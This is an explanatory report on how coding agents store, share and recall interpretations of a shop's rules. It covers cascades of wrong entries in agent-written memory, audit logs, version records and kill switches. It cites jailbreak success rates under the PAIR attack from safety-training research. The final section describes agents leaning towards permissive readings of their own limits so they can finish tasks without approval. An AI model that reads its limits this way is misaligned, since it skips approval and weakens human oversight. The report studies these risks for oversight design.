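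*CRAFT* (2026) is closer to the shop's problem because it studies robot agents when a rule changes without announcement. When situations recurred and the agent could not ask, it relied on memories from before the change and scored 0.298 on a measure of usefulness, compared with 0.317 for a simpler memory that looked up the nearest past cases. A procedure for detecting outdated memories raised the agent's score by 0.027 and made no difference when the rule stayed the same.

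TEPA's method would not work well for rule interpretations. A rebuild that violates version 3 of the database rule does not fail the way a wrong tool does, so whoever changed the rule has to supply the evidence that the entry is out of date.

The shop should therefore link each entry to a version of the rule and have the search tool check the version before an agent sees the results. When a rule changes, the administrator could search for affected entries, as Xiaohongshu's moderators do, and suspend the ALLOW entries under that rule until she has reviewed them. Suspending the whole library at every change would be wasteful if most entries remain correct. Outdated ASK entries do less harm, so she can review them later.

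Old entries should stay in an archive, since deleting them loses information. *AMBER* (2026) found that agents that rewrote their notes retried an action rejected as invalid 1.95 times on average, compared with 1.29 times for agents that only added to theirs. TEPA removes withdrawn entries from ordinary search but keeps them for audits. An archive would also let the shop explain why an agent rebuilt a cache at noon last March.

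### A new model beside an old library

Replacing the model doesn't change the rule, so the recorded outcomes are as right or wrong as before. The new model can read the old entries but may have trouble finding them. Embeddings from different models are not comparable, so a platform that replaces its embedding model has to recompute the embedding for every entry and reset any similarity thresholds. CaseLaw could recompute the embeddings because it keeps the original posts.

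A new model may also describe the same facts in different words. Lu and colleagues had three general-purpose models describe new posts in place of NoteCap, and searched the same frozen library. Precision for safe posts was 85.3% with NoteCap and 80.0% with GPT-6.1-sol, the best of the three. Its descriptions also varied across five runs, and for 11.6% of safe posts the five closest cases were not the same every time. With NoteCap, the closest cases never changed. If NoteCap also wrote the library's descriptions, some of the lost precision may come from the two models describing posts differently. The administrator's fixed list of factors would reduce this problem.

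### Consulting cases or training on them

The shop could also train its next model on old readings so that agents would not need to look them up. Jin, Wu and colleagues (2026) compared both uses of cases in *Reasoning over Precedents Alongside Statutes*, using illustrative examples rather than logged decisions. They adapted deliberative alignment, OpenAI's method of training a model to reason about written safety rules before it answers. Their version, Case-Augmented Deliberative Alignment (CADA), replaces the detailed rules with short ones and examples.

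CADA has a model reason about 500 harmful requests with the short rules and examples in its prompt. The model gets a reward of −1 if it complies, 0 if it refuses without reasoning and 1 if it refuses with reasoning. A penalty keeps it from drifting too far from the original model. After training, it no longer needs the rules or examples in its prompt.

The table shows how often two small models complied with harmful requests under PAIR, an automated attack that keeps rephrasing a request until the model complies. Lower percentages are better.

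| Method | LLaMA-3-8B | Deepthought-8B |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 44.4 | 84.0 |
| Detailed rules in the prompt | 78.3 | 55.8 |
| Short rules and cases in the prompt | 72.2 | 48.4 |
| Training on reasoning from detailed rules | 38.0 | 79.9 |
| Training on reasoning from short rules and cases | 30.5 | 78.6 |
| CADA | 20.4 | 76.2 |

Cases with short rules beat detailed rules in every comparison here. But no test used the short rules alone, so some of the advantage may come from the rules' brevity rather than the cases.

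Whether training beats consultation depends on the model. LLaMA-3-8B became much easier to attack with cases in its prompt and much harder after training. Deepthought-8B, which reasons before it answers, did far better with cases in its prompt than after CADA. A second type of attack produced the same pattern, with a smaller gap for Deepthought-8B (19.8% with cases in the prompt and 23.0% after CADA). Current agents reason before acting, so the Deepthought-8B results are perhaps more relevant to them, but both models date from 2024 and are very small by today's standards.

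Training did have an advantage on harmless requests. Jin and colleagues found that adding detailed rules to the prompt made all their models less helpful, whereas CADA slightly raised the share of harmless requests that the models answered, from 88.0% to 89.1% for LLaMA-3-8B and from 88.8% to 91.2% for Deepthought-8B. The shop could not copy the reward unchanged, because every training request was harmful and refusing was always right, while many of the shop's entries are marked ALLOW.

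Training also makes a reading hard to withdraw. The administrator can correct a library entry in a minute, and agents that search the library will see the correction at once. But a reading learned in training stays until somebody retrains the model, and no record shows which decisions relied on it. The platform might reasonably train on confirmed readings it expects to keep for years, and leave everything else in the library.

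### Old entries as a test for a new model

Before the shop switches models, it can test the new one on old cases. It would give the model the facts and the version of the rule, hide the outcome and reasons, and ask for several decisions on each case to account for random variation. *When Should Agents Remember?* (2026) similarly uses archived cases to test a lesson before an agent saves it. Many lessons that helped with similar tasks did harm in cases just outside their scope, and broad lessons did more harm than specific ones. A new model could also handle ordinary cache rebuilds well but make a mistake on the one with irreplaceable totals, so the test should include such cases.

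A disagreement may mean that the new model misread the rule, but it may also mean that the entry was wrong from the start. Or the entry may omit a fact that the first agent knew. Suppose 90% of the entries are right, the new model is right 95% of the time, and their errors are independent. With only two possible outcomes, they disagree when exactly one of them is wrong:

0.90 × 0.05 + 0.10 × 0.95 = 0.14

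The entry would then be wrong in 9.5 of every 14 disagreements. A new model that repeated all the old model's mistakes would agree with every entry and still be wrong 10% of the time. If the shop chose its next model by agreement rate, it would pick this model over the more accurate one.

Confirmed entries make a better test because a disagreement with the administrator is more likely to be the model's mistake. The shop must keep some of them out of training, or the new model may have memorized the answers.

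The direction of the disagreements also helps explain them. If the new model changes 15 entries from ALLOW to ASK and 15 from ASK to ALLOW, the likely cause is chance or scattered errors. If it changes 28 to ASK and only two to ALLOW, it probably interprets the rule more broadly than the old one did. The administrator would still have to decide a sample of those cases herself, preferably without seeing either answer, to find out which interpretation the shop wants.

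## How a wrong entry spreads in a store that agents write themselves

Making the first decision binding doesn't change the average number of mistakes, but it means the decisions are either all right or all wrong. Suppose 10,000 requests raise the same question about a rule, and each instance has a 5% chance of answering it wrongly. If the instances decide independently, they will almost certainly make between 430 and 570 mistakes in total, while a binding precedent has a 5% chance of producing 10,000 mistakes and otherwise produces none.

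Instances of one model may not be independent even without a library. Let *n* be the number of requests, *p* the error rate and ρ the correlation between the errors of any two instances. The standard deviation of the number of mistakes is

√(*n* *p* (1 − *p*) (1 + (*n* − 1) ρ))

With these numbers, it is 22 when ρ is 0 and 219 when ρ is 0.01. When ρ is 1, it is 2,179, the same as with the binding precedent, because the instances all succeed or fail together even without it.

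Copies of one model probably lie in between. Suppose there is a 4% chance that the model has a fixed misconception about the question, so that every copy gets it wrong, and that otherwise each copy errs at random 1% of the time. Each copy still has an overall error rate of about 5%. Without a library, the shop has a 4% chance of making 10,000 mistakes and otherwise makes about 100. A binding precedent prevents the 100 scattered mistakes and raises the chance of 10,000 only from 4% to about 5%, so most of that risk exists without the library. But the library can also pass the misconception on to the next model, which might otherwise have read the rule correctly.

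### How sensible deciders can follow an early mistake

Entries that are only persuasive can have the same effect. Economists call it an informational cascade when people see what others chose before them and reasonably follow, even against their own judgment. *Stampede to Judgment* (Andrew Daughety and Jennifer Reinganum, 1999) applies the idea to appeals courts of equal rank, which do not bind each other but can treat each other's decisions as evidence of what the law requires. A few early decisions can then lead the other courts to a wrong answer.

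Suppose the right answer is ASK, but ALLOW and ASK seem equally likely beforehand. Each instance in the shop forms its own reading of the rule, and that reading is right 70% of the time. An instance can see the outcomes that earlier instances recorded, but not what they thought before they searched the library.

1. The first instance misreads the rule and records ALLOW.
2. The second also misreads it. Its own reading agrees with the entry, so it records ALLOW.
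3. The third reads the rule correctly as ASK, but two entries favor ALLOW, and each is as reliable as its own reading. The odds in favor of ALLOW are (0.7/0.3)² × (0.3/0.7) = 0.7/0.3, which means a probability of 70%. It records ALLOW.
4. The fourth also reads the rule as ASK. The third would have recorded ALLOW whatever it had read, so its entry is no evidence, and the fourth faces the same odds as the third did. It records ALLOW too.

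Every later instance is in the same position, so the library could eventually contain a thousand ALLOW entries that rest on two misreadings. If each instance follows its own reading when the evidence is evenly balanced, the library settles on the wrong answer with probability 0.3² / (0.3² + 0.7²), or 15.5%, which is better than the 30% error rate of an instance working alone. But the majority of a hundred independent readings would almost never be wrong, so the cascade discards nearly all the information the instances have.

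A language model is unlikely to do this calculation. If it only counts entries, it will become more confident with each one, even though the third and later entries add no information.

The shop could reduce the problem by having each instance write down its own reading before it searches, then storing that reading with the final outcome. The fourth instance would then see two readings for ALLOW and one for ASK, and its own reading for ASK would make it two each. The stored readings would also show the administrator that instances disagree. An administrator who looks only for conflicting outcomes would miss a cascade, because the outcomes in a cascade agree. Similarly, the US Supreme Court often takes up a question because appeals courts have split on it, so it is less likely to notice a mistake that they all share.

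### One false record in a growing store

Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Cleaning and Captured Anyway*, measured what language models do when they keep reading and adding to the same store. Their main tests used invented facts, such as a figure of 68.91 million for a company called Baldrix Holdings. The store starts with ten records, and the false ones have one digit changed. At each of 150 steps, the system draws eight records at random, the agent answers a plain question about the fact, and the answer becomes a new record. Records are never changed or removed, and the prompt doesn't warn that some may be false.

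Whether false records spread depends on how often the agent copies them. Suppose a store holds ten records, one of them false. A random draw of eight will include the false record 80% of the time. If the agent copies it in 20% of those draws and otherwise answers correctly, the next record will be false with probability 0.8 × 0.2, or 16%. Only 10% of the existing records are false, so the false share tends to rise. If the agent copies the false record in 10% of the draws that include it, the probability is 8%, and the false share tends to fall.

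In general, let the store have *n* records, one of them false, and let the agent see *k* of them. The draw includes the false record with probability *k*/*n*, and the agent then copies it with probability γ. The false share tends to grow when

γ × *k*/*n* > 1/*n*, which simplifies to γ > 1/*k*

The size of the store cancels out, so the threshold for an agent that sees eight records is 1/8, or 12.5%. The formula also works approximately for several false records if they are rare enough that a draw seldom contains two.

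Chen and colleagues tested the threshold on 36 real capital cities. The false answer was another real capital, and one record in ten was false at the start. In 353 of 360 runs, the false share ended higher than it started if the copy probability was above 1/*k*, and lower if it was below.

Showing agents fewer entries seems safer, since the threshold is 33% for three entries and 12.5% for eight, but the evidence is mixed. Among stores that began 10% false, none ended mostly false when the agent saw one entry at a time, compared with 53% when it saw eight. But the share was higher with two entries (40%) than with four (23%). Showing fewer entries also gives agents fewer chances of finding a good precedent.

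Below the threshold, a library can still make errors more common, because agents also make fresh mistakes. Suppose an agent sees three entries and copies a lone wrong one 20% of the time, and suppose it misreads the rule 2% of the time when all three are right. If *f*, the wrong share of the library, is small, about 3*f* of the searches return a wrong entry. The share settles where

*f* = 0.20 × 3*f* + 0.02 × (1 − 3*f*)

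This gives an *f* of about 4.3%, roughly twice the error rate of agents that see no wrong entries.

### Why stores end near one of two extremes

The threshold describes how stores behave on average, and individual stores can behave very differently. In one test, five open models each worked through 44 invented facts, with a separate store for each fact. Nine of the ten original records in each store were false. Of the 220 stores, 39 ended with at most 31% of their records false, averaging 16%, and 173 ended with at least 51% false, averaging 95%. The other eight ended in between.

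In two runs of Gemma 3 27B, a Google model, the first draw from the store contained seven false records and one true one. In one run, the agent gave the true figure at that step and the next, and the store ended 7% false. In the other, it gave the false figure, and the store ended 99% false. Each answer changes the mix of records that later draws come from, and an agent that sees more false records is more likely to add another. When Chen and colleagues replaced the agent with a biased coin that ignored the store, 113 of 300 stores ended between 35% and 50% false, compared with seven of the 220 stores written by agents.

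The outcome occurs even when the store doesn't start full of errors. This table shows Gemma's results for different starting shares of false records.

| False at the start | Runs | Ended mostly false |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 20 | 50% |
| 30% | 20 | 70% |
| 50% | 20 | 75% |
| 90% | 44 | 68% |

When one record in ten was false at the start, half the stores still ended up mostly false. Larger models did no better in a test that began with 90% true records. The false figure took over in all 20 runs with Claude Sonnet 4.5 and in 14 of 20 with GPT-4o, though neither model is current.

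An average over many questions would hide this pattern. The 220 stores ended 79% false on average, but only 18 of them were within ten points of that figure. A shop whose library is 95% correct might have a few wrong entries on every question, or it might have one question on which nearly every entry is wrong. To tell which, the shop needs to check accuracy on each question separately.

Changing models might not help much with a question that tends to produce false entries. In the 220 runs, differences between the invented facts explained 57.9% of the variation in results, while differences between the models explained 6.0%. In another test, all five models ended with mostly false stores on the same four of nine facts and mostly true ones on the other five. So even models from different makers can make strongly correlated errors.

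Agents resist false records better when they already know the answer. When all eight records gave the same false answer, models copied it 41% of the time for the capitals they knew best, 71% of the time for the capitals they knew least well, and every time for invented facts. A borderline reading of a rule is probably closer to an unfamiliar fact than to a famous capital, because the model doesn't already have a settled answer.

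Conflicting answers can reveal errors even when most of a store is false. When 90% of the records were false, four models answered correctly in only 13% to 23% of single tries. But when they tried each item eight times, with a new draw of records each time, they gave the true answer at least once for 63% to 75% of the items. The shop could decide a sample of cases several times using different entries, and send those with conflicting results to the administrator.

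### Early checks and the order of search results

Chen and colleagues also tested a remedy. They added records guaranteed to be true to the store, on top of the agent's own 150 answers, and varied when they added them. In the shop, this would be like the administrator adding some entries of her own. The table shows the percentage of stores that started 90% false and ended mostly false. Without any added records, 47% did.

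| True records added | At the start | Spread evenly | At the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 20 | 27 | 40 |
| 15 | 20 | 33 | 40 |
| 45 | 7 | 20 | 47 |

Five true records at the start did as well as 45 spread evenly. Each figure comes from only 15 runs, so a single run shifts it by about seven points and small differences mean little. The last column looks worse partly because late records can influence few of the agent's answers. But when the researchers used 44 facts and 45, 75 or 120 true records, early records again gave the best results and late ones the worst.

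True records help more when they are added early, mainly because the store is still small. Adding 15 true records to a store of ten, nine of them false, lowers the false share from 90% to 36%. Adding 15 to a store of 145 that is also 90% false lowers it only to about 82%. Early true records also improve everything the agent writes afterwards. The administrator should therefore review the first few entries on a new question as they arrive, even if that leaves her less time for later ones.

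The way a library searches makes the first entries matter even more. Drawing records at random is unrealistic, so Chen and colleagues also tried retrieval by text similarity. Stores that began 10% false then ended mostly false in 3% of runs, compared with 53% under random drawing. For stores that began 90% false, the share of runs that ended mostly false rose from 93% to 100%. The search kept returning the same eight records, so new ones had little influence. Two other search methods could not tell the near-identical records apart and returned the oldest. This would help a library with good early entries, but one with bad early entries might never recover by itself.

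All these results assume that no entry is ever removed from the store. An administrator who overrules an entry can also remove it from search, which helps much more than adding a correct entry beside it. The study is a preprint whose code and data are not yet public, and other researchers still need to confirm its findings.

### Filters that compare new entries with old ones

A shop without enough administrator time might let software decide which entries to store. One rule is to accept a new entry only if it agrees with most of the entries the agent retrieved. Chen and colleagues tested this rule on all five models. It helped or made no difference when 10% of the store's initial entries were false, but did harm or made no difference when 90% were. In a later test with three models, the share of false entries at the end averaged 73%, 75% and 93% without the rule, and 99% for every model with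 it.

If nine of ten records are false, any draw of eight contains at least seven false ones. The filter then rejects every correct answer and accepts every false answer that matches the false records. As a result, the store can never gain a second true record, even from an agent that would sometimes have corrected it without the filter.

Zhang and Li (2026), in *ConsistencyGate*, report that a similar filter reduces errors. Before storing a fact, their system prompts a language model five times to rate, from 0 to 1, how strongly the source supports it, and stores the fact only if the ratings average at least 0.7. They tested it on equal numbers of correct facts and copies with one detail changed, so without the filter half the stored facts were wrong. With the filter, the share fell to 34.1% and 36.7% in two sets of real conversations, and to 1.2% in a set of short artificial texts.

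The filter's results on real conversations are modest. In the first set, which had 50 correct facts and 50 wrong ones, it stored 58% of the correct facts (about 29) and, going by the reported rates, about 15 of the wrong ones. In the second set, it stored 93% of the correct facts but also more than half of the wrong ones. Zhang and Li regard the results on artificial texts as an upper bound, because the errors in those texts were unusually easy to spot.

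The two studies are compatible because their filters compare new entries with different things. In the artificial texts, Zhang and Li's filter checks a fact against the passage it came from, which earlier mistakes cannot change. In the conversation tests, it looks for support in the agent's memory, where the researchers had already put the correct facts. Chen and colleagues' majority filter compares an answer with whatever the agent has already written, right or wrong. They point out that their filter is simpler than those in real use, and they don't claim that their result applies to those filters.

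An agent's interpretation of a rule would be checked against the rule and the facts of the case. This check can catch an entry that misquotes the rule or leaves out a fact, but it cannot settle what unclear words mean. A model that shares the first agent's misconception will also approve the entry. Re-deciding retrieved entries with a second model, as in the refund experiments, has the same weakness. A filter based on agreement would be safer if it compared new entries only with those the administrator has confirmed.

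Labels showing where each record came from could not replace such confirmation. Chen and colleagues found that the labels made one model much less likely to copy false records and another much more likely to. The labels helped reliably only when they indicated whether a record was true. "Confirmed by the administrator" should indicate this, but "written by a coding agent" does little to distinguish true records from false ones if agents write nearly everything.

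### Agents repeat their own past work

The same feedback appears when agents do practical tasks. In *How Memory Management Impacts LLM Agents*, Xiong, Lin and colleagues (2025) studied three agents that store past tasks and what they did, then retrieve similar ones as examples. One writes code to answer questions about health records, one plans routes for a self-driving car, and one identifies attacks on a network. Most of the tests used GPT-4o-mini, a small model from 2024.

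The more closely a new task resembled a retrieved one, the more closely the agent's output resembled the old output. Xiong and colleagues call this experience-following. It fits the refund experiments, where past outcomes had much more influence when the cases were near-copies. It also means that as a memory grows, the agent finds closer matches and follows the old work more closely, whether or not that work was good.

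The researchers compared four ways of deciding what to store. The table gives the percentage of tasks each agent did successfully.

| What the agent added to its memory | Health records | Driving | Network attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 16.9 | 40.5 | 60.3 |
| Everything | 13.0 | 32.5 | 60.0 |
| Work that a language model approved | 31.4 | 37.0 | 60.7 |
| Work that matched the known answer | 38.9 | 50.9 | 63.3 |

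Agents that stored everything did worse than agents that added nothing to a small set of examples. Having a language model approve entries helped a lot in one task and hardly at all in another. In the driving task, it left the agent worse off than using only the original examples. The strict check gave the best results in all three tasks.

To measure the effect of old errors, the researchers replaced the driving agent's stored outputs with correct ones. Performance improved at once, and the gap between the corrected and uncorrected versions widened over time when the agent stored every output or only those the language model approved.

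Deleting bad records also depends on a reliable judge. Xiong and colleagues removed records that had led to poor results over several uses. With the strict check, deletion raised the success rate in all three tasks, for example from 63.3% to 67.7% for network attacks. With the language model as judge, deletion lowered the rate for network attacks from 60.7% to 53.1%, because the judge sometimes removed good examples. A shop that lets a model delete precedents could lose correct readings in the same way.

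Memory may also pass on habits of style, but the evidence is inconsistent. In *Memory Contagion* (Liu, 2026), an evaluator that favored long answers chose which answers to store, and later agents retrieved them. The preference spread to later answers from DeepSeek V4-Chat in three runs, but not to those from the newer DeepSeek V4-Pro, or from Claude Sonnet 4.6 in a single run. A preference for citing authorities did not spread in any of 15 controlled runs, although the abstract includes a positive figure from one run that Liu could not replicate. A habit of reading rules broadly might spread through a precedent library in the same way, but the study gives little reason to expect this with current models.

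### Storing cases or the rules drawn from them

Suppose several agents have rebuilt caches without approval. The library could keep those cases, or an agent could condense them into a rule such as "caches are exempt from the approval requirement". The rule is shorter and easier to find, but it omits the condition that the shop can recompute the cache's contents. An agent that follows the rule might destroy the only surviving totals for deleted orders.

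Wang, Panaganti and Zhou (2026) compared the two approaches in *More Memory, Worse Agents*. Their agents did household tasks in a text-based world, shopped on a simulated website and carried out simple science experiments. The agents filled their memories from training tasks over ten rounds, and the researchers then tested them on new tasks. The table gives success rates averaged over the three kinds of task and three models.

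| What the agent kept | Success rate (%) |
|---|---|
| Records of past tasks | 53.5 |
| Rules and summaries drawn from them | 49.0 |
| Both | 49.3 |
| Records, with guidance written for each task and then discarded | 59.9 |

The last method, Anti-Persistence, is the researchers' own proposal. The agent retrieves old records and may use them directly or write advice from them for the task at hand. It then keeps the new record and discards the advice. The method also learns which kind of advice works best, so its lead over plain records may not come entirely from discarding the advice.

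A more direct comparison changed only whether the agent kept the advice for later use. Discarding it raised success rates in all four settings. Llama 4 Scout succeeded on 54.7% of household tasks when it discarded the advice and 26.7% when it stored it. For the stronger Qwen3-Coder-Next, the figures were 96.0% and 92.7%. Stronger models may lose less performance by storing rules, though two models are too few to be sure.

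Wang and colleagues also describe how an error can survive the deletion of the rule that caused it. Agents follow a bad rule, and the store keeps records of what they did. After somebody deletes the rule, another agent reads the records, sees that several others did the same thing, and infers the rule again. The researchers found associations between earlier and later rules that fit this account but do not prove that one caused the other.

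This is a good reason to keep an accurate list of the earlier entries behind each new one. If the administrator overrules the sales page entry, she also needs to find the entries that followed it, and the ones that followed those. She should suspend them until she has reviewed them, since some may be right for other reasons. The system should record every entry that an agent retrieved, not only those the agent says it relied on, because an agent may not report everything that influenced it. Wang and colleagues keep such links for analysis even after the original rule is gone.

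The findings also bear on the choice between Horty's two models. The result model, which ignores the stated reason, is close to storing cases. In the reason model, the reason works like a small rule that can apply well beyond the original case. The library should still keep reasons, because people need them to check and challenge a reading. But perhaps a reason should bind later agents only after the administrator has approved it. Until then, agents would rely on the facts and outcome by default.

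### Measuring the spread of a misreading

These studies all used factual questions or tasks with measurable success, not interpretations of rules, so the researchers could always tell when an answer was wrong. The strict check that worked so well for Xiong and colleagues compared each result with a known answer, but in the shop only the administrator can supply one.

In Chen and colleagues' experiment, every record in the store answered exactly the question the agent faced, but a rule can cover cases that differ from the one in an entry. An agent in the shop may notice that its case is different and decline to follow a wrong entry, which would slow the spread. It could also apply the wrong entry to cases that the first agent never considered, which would speed it up. Nobody has measured which effect is larger.

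The shop could use a test copy of its library to get a first estimate of whether wrong entries would spread. The administrator would choose questions she has already decided and, for each one, plant one wrong entry among several correct ones. Agents would then decide new cases and add each decision to the test library. If agents see five entries at a time and follow the lone wrong one in more than about a fifth of the searches that return it, wrong entries will tend to multiply. She should run each question many times from the same starting point, because one clean run may only mean that the first agent happened to read the rule correctly.

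## Memory shared by groups of agents

To find every entry that relies directly or indirectly on a mistaken one, the administrator needs a record of who wrote each entry and what it was based on. Companies already offer shared memory for groups of agents, and some of these products keep such records. The products mostly store facts about customers, projects and code. Whether they could also store interpretations of rules depends largely on how they handle corrections.

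### Four ways a shared memory can fail

*Governed Shared Memory for Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (Margalit, Cohen-Inger and colleagues, 2026) describes four failures and a control for each. The shop examples are invented.

| Failure | Example in the shop | Control |
|---|---|---|
| Leakage | An agent retrieves a reading that applies only to another department. | Check the agent's permissions at every retrieval. |
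| Stale propagation | The administrator overrules an entry, but some agents still retrieve the old version. | Pass each change on promptly to every agent that may see it. |
| Persisting contradiction | One entry allows a cache rebuild, another requires approval for it, and a search returns both. | Mark the older entry as outdated and link it to its replacement. |
| Lost provenance | Nobody can tell which agent wrote an entry or what it relied on. | Store the writer and the earlier entries behind each new one. |

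The researchers tested these controls on MemClaw, a memory service that companies' agents can write to and search. Three of the five work for Caura.ai, and the group built both the service and the test. They acknowledge that this is not an independent audit, and they report several results unfavorable to the service.

Provenance worked best. The researchers wrote 50 chains of four records, in which each record named the one before it, and traced each chain from its last record to its first. All 50 chains were complete and named the right writers, and each step took about 0.3 seconds. However, the test program supplied the links, and an agent that omits one breaks the chain. The researchers did not test tracing forward from a bad entry to everything that came after it, which a recall also requires. Earlier runs lost some chains because the service accepts only ten writes per second from each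 customer, a limit that hundreds of busy instances could exceed.

Changes spread quickly within a group. Three agents each looked for 40 new records that another agent in their group had written, and they succeeded in 117 of 120 attempts. In a separate check of eight records, each appeared in the first search after it was written, typically within a second.

The permission checks had gaps. In the main leakage test, 72 of 164 searches returned a record the agent should not have seen. An agent could also fetch another group's record directly if it knew the record's identifier, because the program checked only that the agent and the record belonged to the same customer. The operator fixed this second gap a day later, and all 36 repeat attempts failed. The researchers report no similar fix for search. In a library of readings, such a leak could do harm even if the entry contains nothing secret,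 because an agent in the shop might follow a permissive reading that the warehouse adopted for its own, looser rule.

### Corrections that look like duplicates

The result on contradictions matters most for a precedent library. The researchers tried to write 200 pairs of conflicting records, such as two different regions for the same program. The service accepted both records in 90 pairs, and it marked the older one as outdated every time. But it rejected 206 of the 400 records before checking for contradictions, because they looked like copies of stored records.

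The test's repetitive wording is part of the reason, though Margalit and colleagues could not say how much it contributed. The rest comes from checking for duplicates before contradictions. "The program runs in region A" and "the program runs in region B" are nearly the same text, so a duplicate filter tends to reject records that correct earlier ones. An entry that changes ALLOW to ASK and keeps the same facts would look even more like a duplicate. The researchers suggest checking for contradictions first.

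Even with that change, the service would settle some conflicts between readings wrongly. In the test, the newer record always replaced the older one. That is sensible for a shipping address, but if the administrator writes ASK on Monday and an agent writes ALLOW on Tuesday, the agent's entry should not replace the administrator's. The library would have to compare the writers' authority before comparing the dates.

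It would also need a different test for conflict from MemClaw's, which looks for two values in a field that can hold only one, such as a region. Two entries about caches can have opposite outcomes and still be consistent, as when one rebuild blocks customers' orders and the other doesn't. The reason model's test would work here because it considers the facts and reasons of both cases.

### Team Memory

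The Chinese technology company Tencent released a beta version of Team Memory in August 2026. *Tencent's Team Memory shares AI agent memory across a team* (Kerner, 2026) describes four kinds of content: past conversations, documents, maps of a codebase, and "skills", which are procedures that agents extract from completed work. An item's owner can keep it private, share it with the team, restrict it to certain people or agents, or assign it to a single agent. New items are private by default, and skills go through a review before anyone shares them.

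A reading of the database rule would fit into this system fairly easily. It could start as a private item that the administrator reviews before other agents see it. Tencent Cloud's *TencentDB Agent Memory Tops 20,000 GitHub Stars in 90 Days* (2026), a press release, adds that each item has an owner, a version, a status and a usage history. The usage history would help the shop find which agents had retrieved a bad entry. The company also says teams can keep their stored memory when they change models.

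Correction is the weak point. Kerner found nothing in Tencent's documentation about how to correct or expire a fact that other agents have already reused, or how to settle a disagreement between two agents' memories. Within hours of the launch, one user pointed out that a wrong fact now reaches every teammate's agent, and another asked whose memory takes precedence when two agents contradict each other about the same code. Tencent's press release, published six days after Kerner's article, mentions neither problem.

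### Little research on withdrawing memories

Researchers have studied storing and finding memories much more than withdrawing them. *Always-On Agents* (Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues, 2026) classifies 435 works on agents with lasting memory by the operations they deal with, and a work can count under several.

| Operation | Works |
|---|---|
| Retrieving | 269 |
| Writing | 200 |
| Auditing | 88 |
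| Forgetting | 66 |
| Rolling back decisions that a bad memory affected | 27 |

None of the 435 works in the survey reports how often recovery from a corrupted memory succeeds or what resources it takes. Only 72 deal with authority, meaning what entitles a stored item to influence an action. The survey doesn't cover the whole field, but its search specifically targeted work on rollback, authority and deletion, so these gaps probably don't come from overlooking those topics. The share of works that deal with auditing, forgetting or rollback rose from 12% in 2023 to 46% in 2026.

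Ding and colleagues also list the memory controls that developers document publicly for products including ChatGPT, Copilot and Claude Code. Users can view and delete saved memories or edit instruction files, and some companies can restrict what their employees' assistants remember. The list includes no library of rule interpretations, but it covers only features that customers can use, so a developer may still keep such a library internally. Anthropic and OpenAI publish rules for their models, but these rules don't record how running copies have interpreted them.

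### Records that show which rule applied

Before the shop can withdraw a reading, it has to know which wording of the rule the agent was interpreting. If the administrator edits the database rule in place, an old entry will appear to interpret the new wording. Oswal and Cadeddu (2026), in *Five Primitives for Governing Autonomous AI Agents at Runtime*, faced the same problem because their customers can change the definitions of actions such as "send an email". In their design, each change creates a new version and leaves the old one unaltered, and the record of each decision points to the version that governed it.

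The shop could treat its rules, its list of factors and its entries the same way. The record of a cache rebuild would then point to version 2 of the database rule and version 1 of the sales page entry. If somebody later added a limit to that entry, the record would still show that the agent had not seen the limit.

In the shop, the library software should fill in these pointers itself, recording the version of the rule, the writer and the entries that the search returned. A false version number looks just like a true one, so it is harder to catch later than a wrong decision. In a companion paper by the same two researchers, *Separating Disclosure from Authorization* (2026), the server looks up the version itself and rejects any request in which the agent's software tries to supply it.

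The records also need protection against later changes. A hash is a short code computed from a record's contents, and it changes if anyone alters them. In a hash chain, the code for each record also depends on the code before it:

*h*ᵢ = H(*record*ᵢ, *h*ᵢ₋₁)

If somebody changes an entry from last March, its code no longer matches the one used in the next record. Oswal and Cadeddu also sign each record with a secret key and let customers check the chain with a separate tool. They admit that an operator who controls both the database and the key could rewrite and re-sign the history. Only someone with an earlier copy could then prove the change, so the shop should regularly give a copy to an outside auditor.

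A permanent record creates a privacy problem, since refund entries may contain customers' details. The design in *Separating Disclosure from Authorization* stores a hash in place of the full details. Anyone who has the original can confirm that it matches the hash, but if the shop deletes the original, nobody can check the reading against the facts.

Both papers come from Aurite AI, which develops the system they describe. The system runs only in a few private pilots, and the papers report no measured outcomes. They do describe some failures, such as a checking program that verified nothing for fifty days while reporting that it was ready. An intact chain proves what the agents recorded but not that they read the rule correctly.

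### Recalling the sales page entry

Suppose five weeks after an agent wrote the sales page entry, the administrator decides the entry was wrong. She wanted a person to approve any change to figures the accountants had already used, even if the shop could recompute them. Recomputed totals can differ from the old ones because customers return goods after the accountants have closed the month. By then, four other entries are connected to the first.

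| Entry | Outcome | Link to earlier entries | After her review |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Daily sales totals | ALLOW | None | Overruled |
| 2. Monthly sales totals | ALLOW | Followed entry 1 | Overruled |
| 3. Supplier commissions | ALLOW | Followed entry 2 | Overruled |
| 4. Only surviving totals for old orders | ASK | Distinguished entry 1 | Kept |
| 5. Search index | ALLOW | Followed entry 1 | Confirmed, with a new reason |

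She suspends entry 1 before investigating, so that no new decisions rely on it. The software then follows the links forward and suspends entries 2, 3 and 5. It has to follow indirect links too, because entry 3 does not mention entry 1. Entry 4 can stay in use, since it tells agents to ask and its writer had declined to follow entry 1. Ding and colleagues describe a procedure that works in the same order. It withdraws everything derived from the bad record, then restores only what passes a new check. The procedure fails if an agent has merged several entries into a summary without listing them.

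The administrator confirms entry 5 because the search index contains no figures that accountants use. She replaces the other ALLOW entries with a new ASK entry that includes her reason and a reference to the entries it overrules. A duplicate filter must not block the new entry.

The shop also needs a log of actions that lists the entries each agent had retrieved, because many agents will have followed these entries and rebuilt a cache without writing anything new to the library. If the log lists 40 rebuilds, and nine of them replaced figures that the accountants had used, the administrator has to tell the accountants about those nine. A rebuild discards the old contents, so she can recover the earlier figures only from a backup. If an agent has already paid commissions from a recomputed table, withdrawing the entry will not bring the money back, and Ding and colleagues warn that an agent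 restored to an earlier state may repeat a payment.

Running instances are another problem, because one that retrieved entry 1 an hour ago still has it in its context window, even if the library has since changed. The system Oswal and Cadeddu describe checks a kill switch before every action, so an order to stop an agent takes effect at the agent's next step. The shop could similarly use a hook to check before each rebuild that the entry the agent relies on is still in force.

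Following the links should take seconds, but reviewing the 40 rebuilds and four related entries would take the administrator a little over two hours at three minutes each. The work would grow quickly if every search returned five entries and the log treated all five as equally important. The log should therefore record whether an agent followed each entry, distinguished it or only retrieved it, so that she can review the followed ones first.

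### Agents that interpret their own limits

An agent that interprets the database rule is deciding what it is allowed to do. It can finish the task at once if it reads the rule as ALLOW, but if it reads the rule as ASK, it has to wait for the administrator, who may refuse. Training that rewards finished tasks could therefore make an agent lean towards permissive readings even if it doesn't intend to evade the rule. A permissive entry also makes later tasks easier for every instance that retrieves it.

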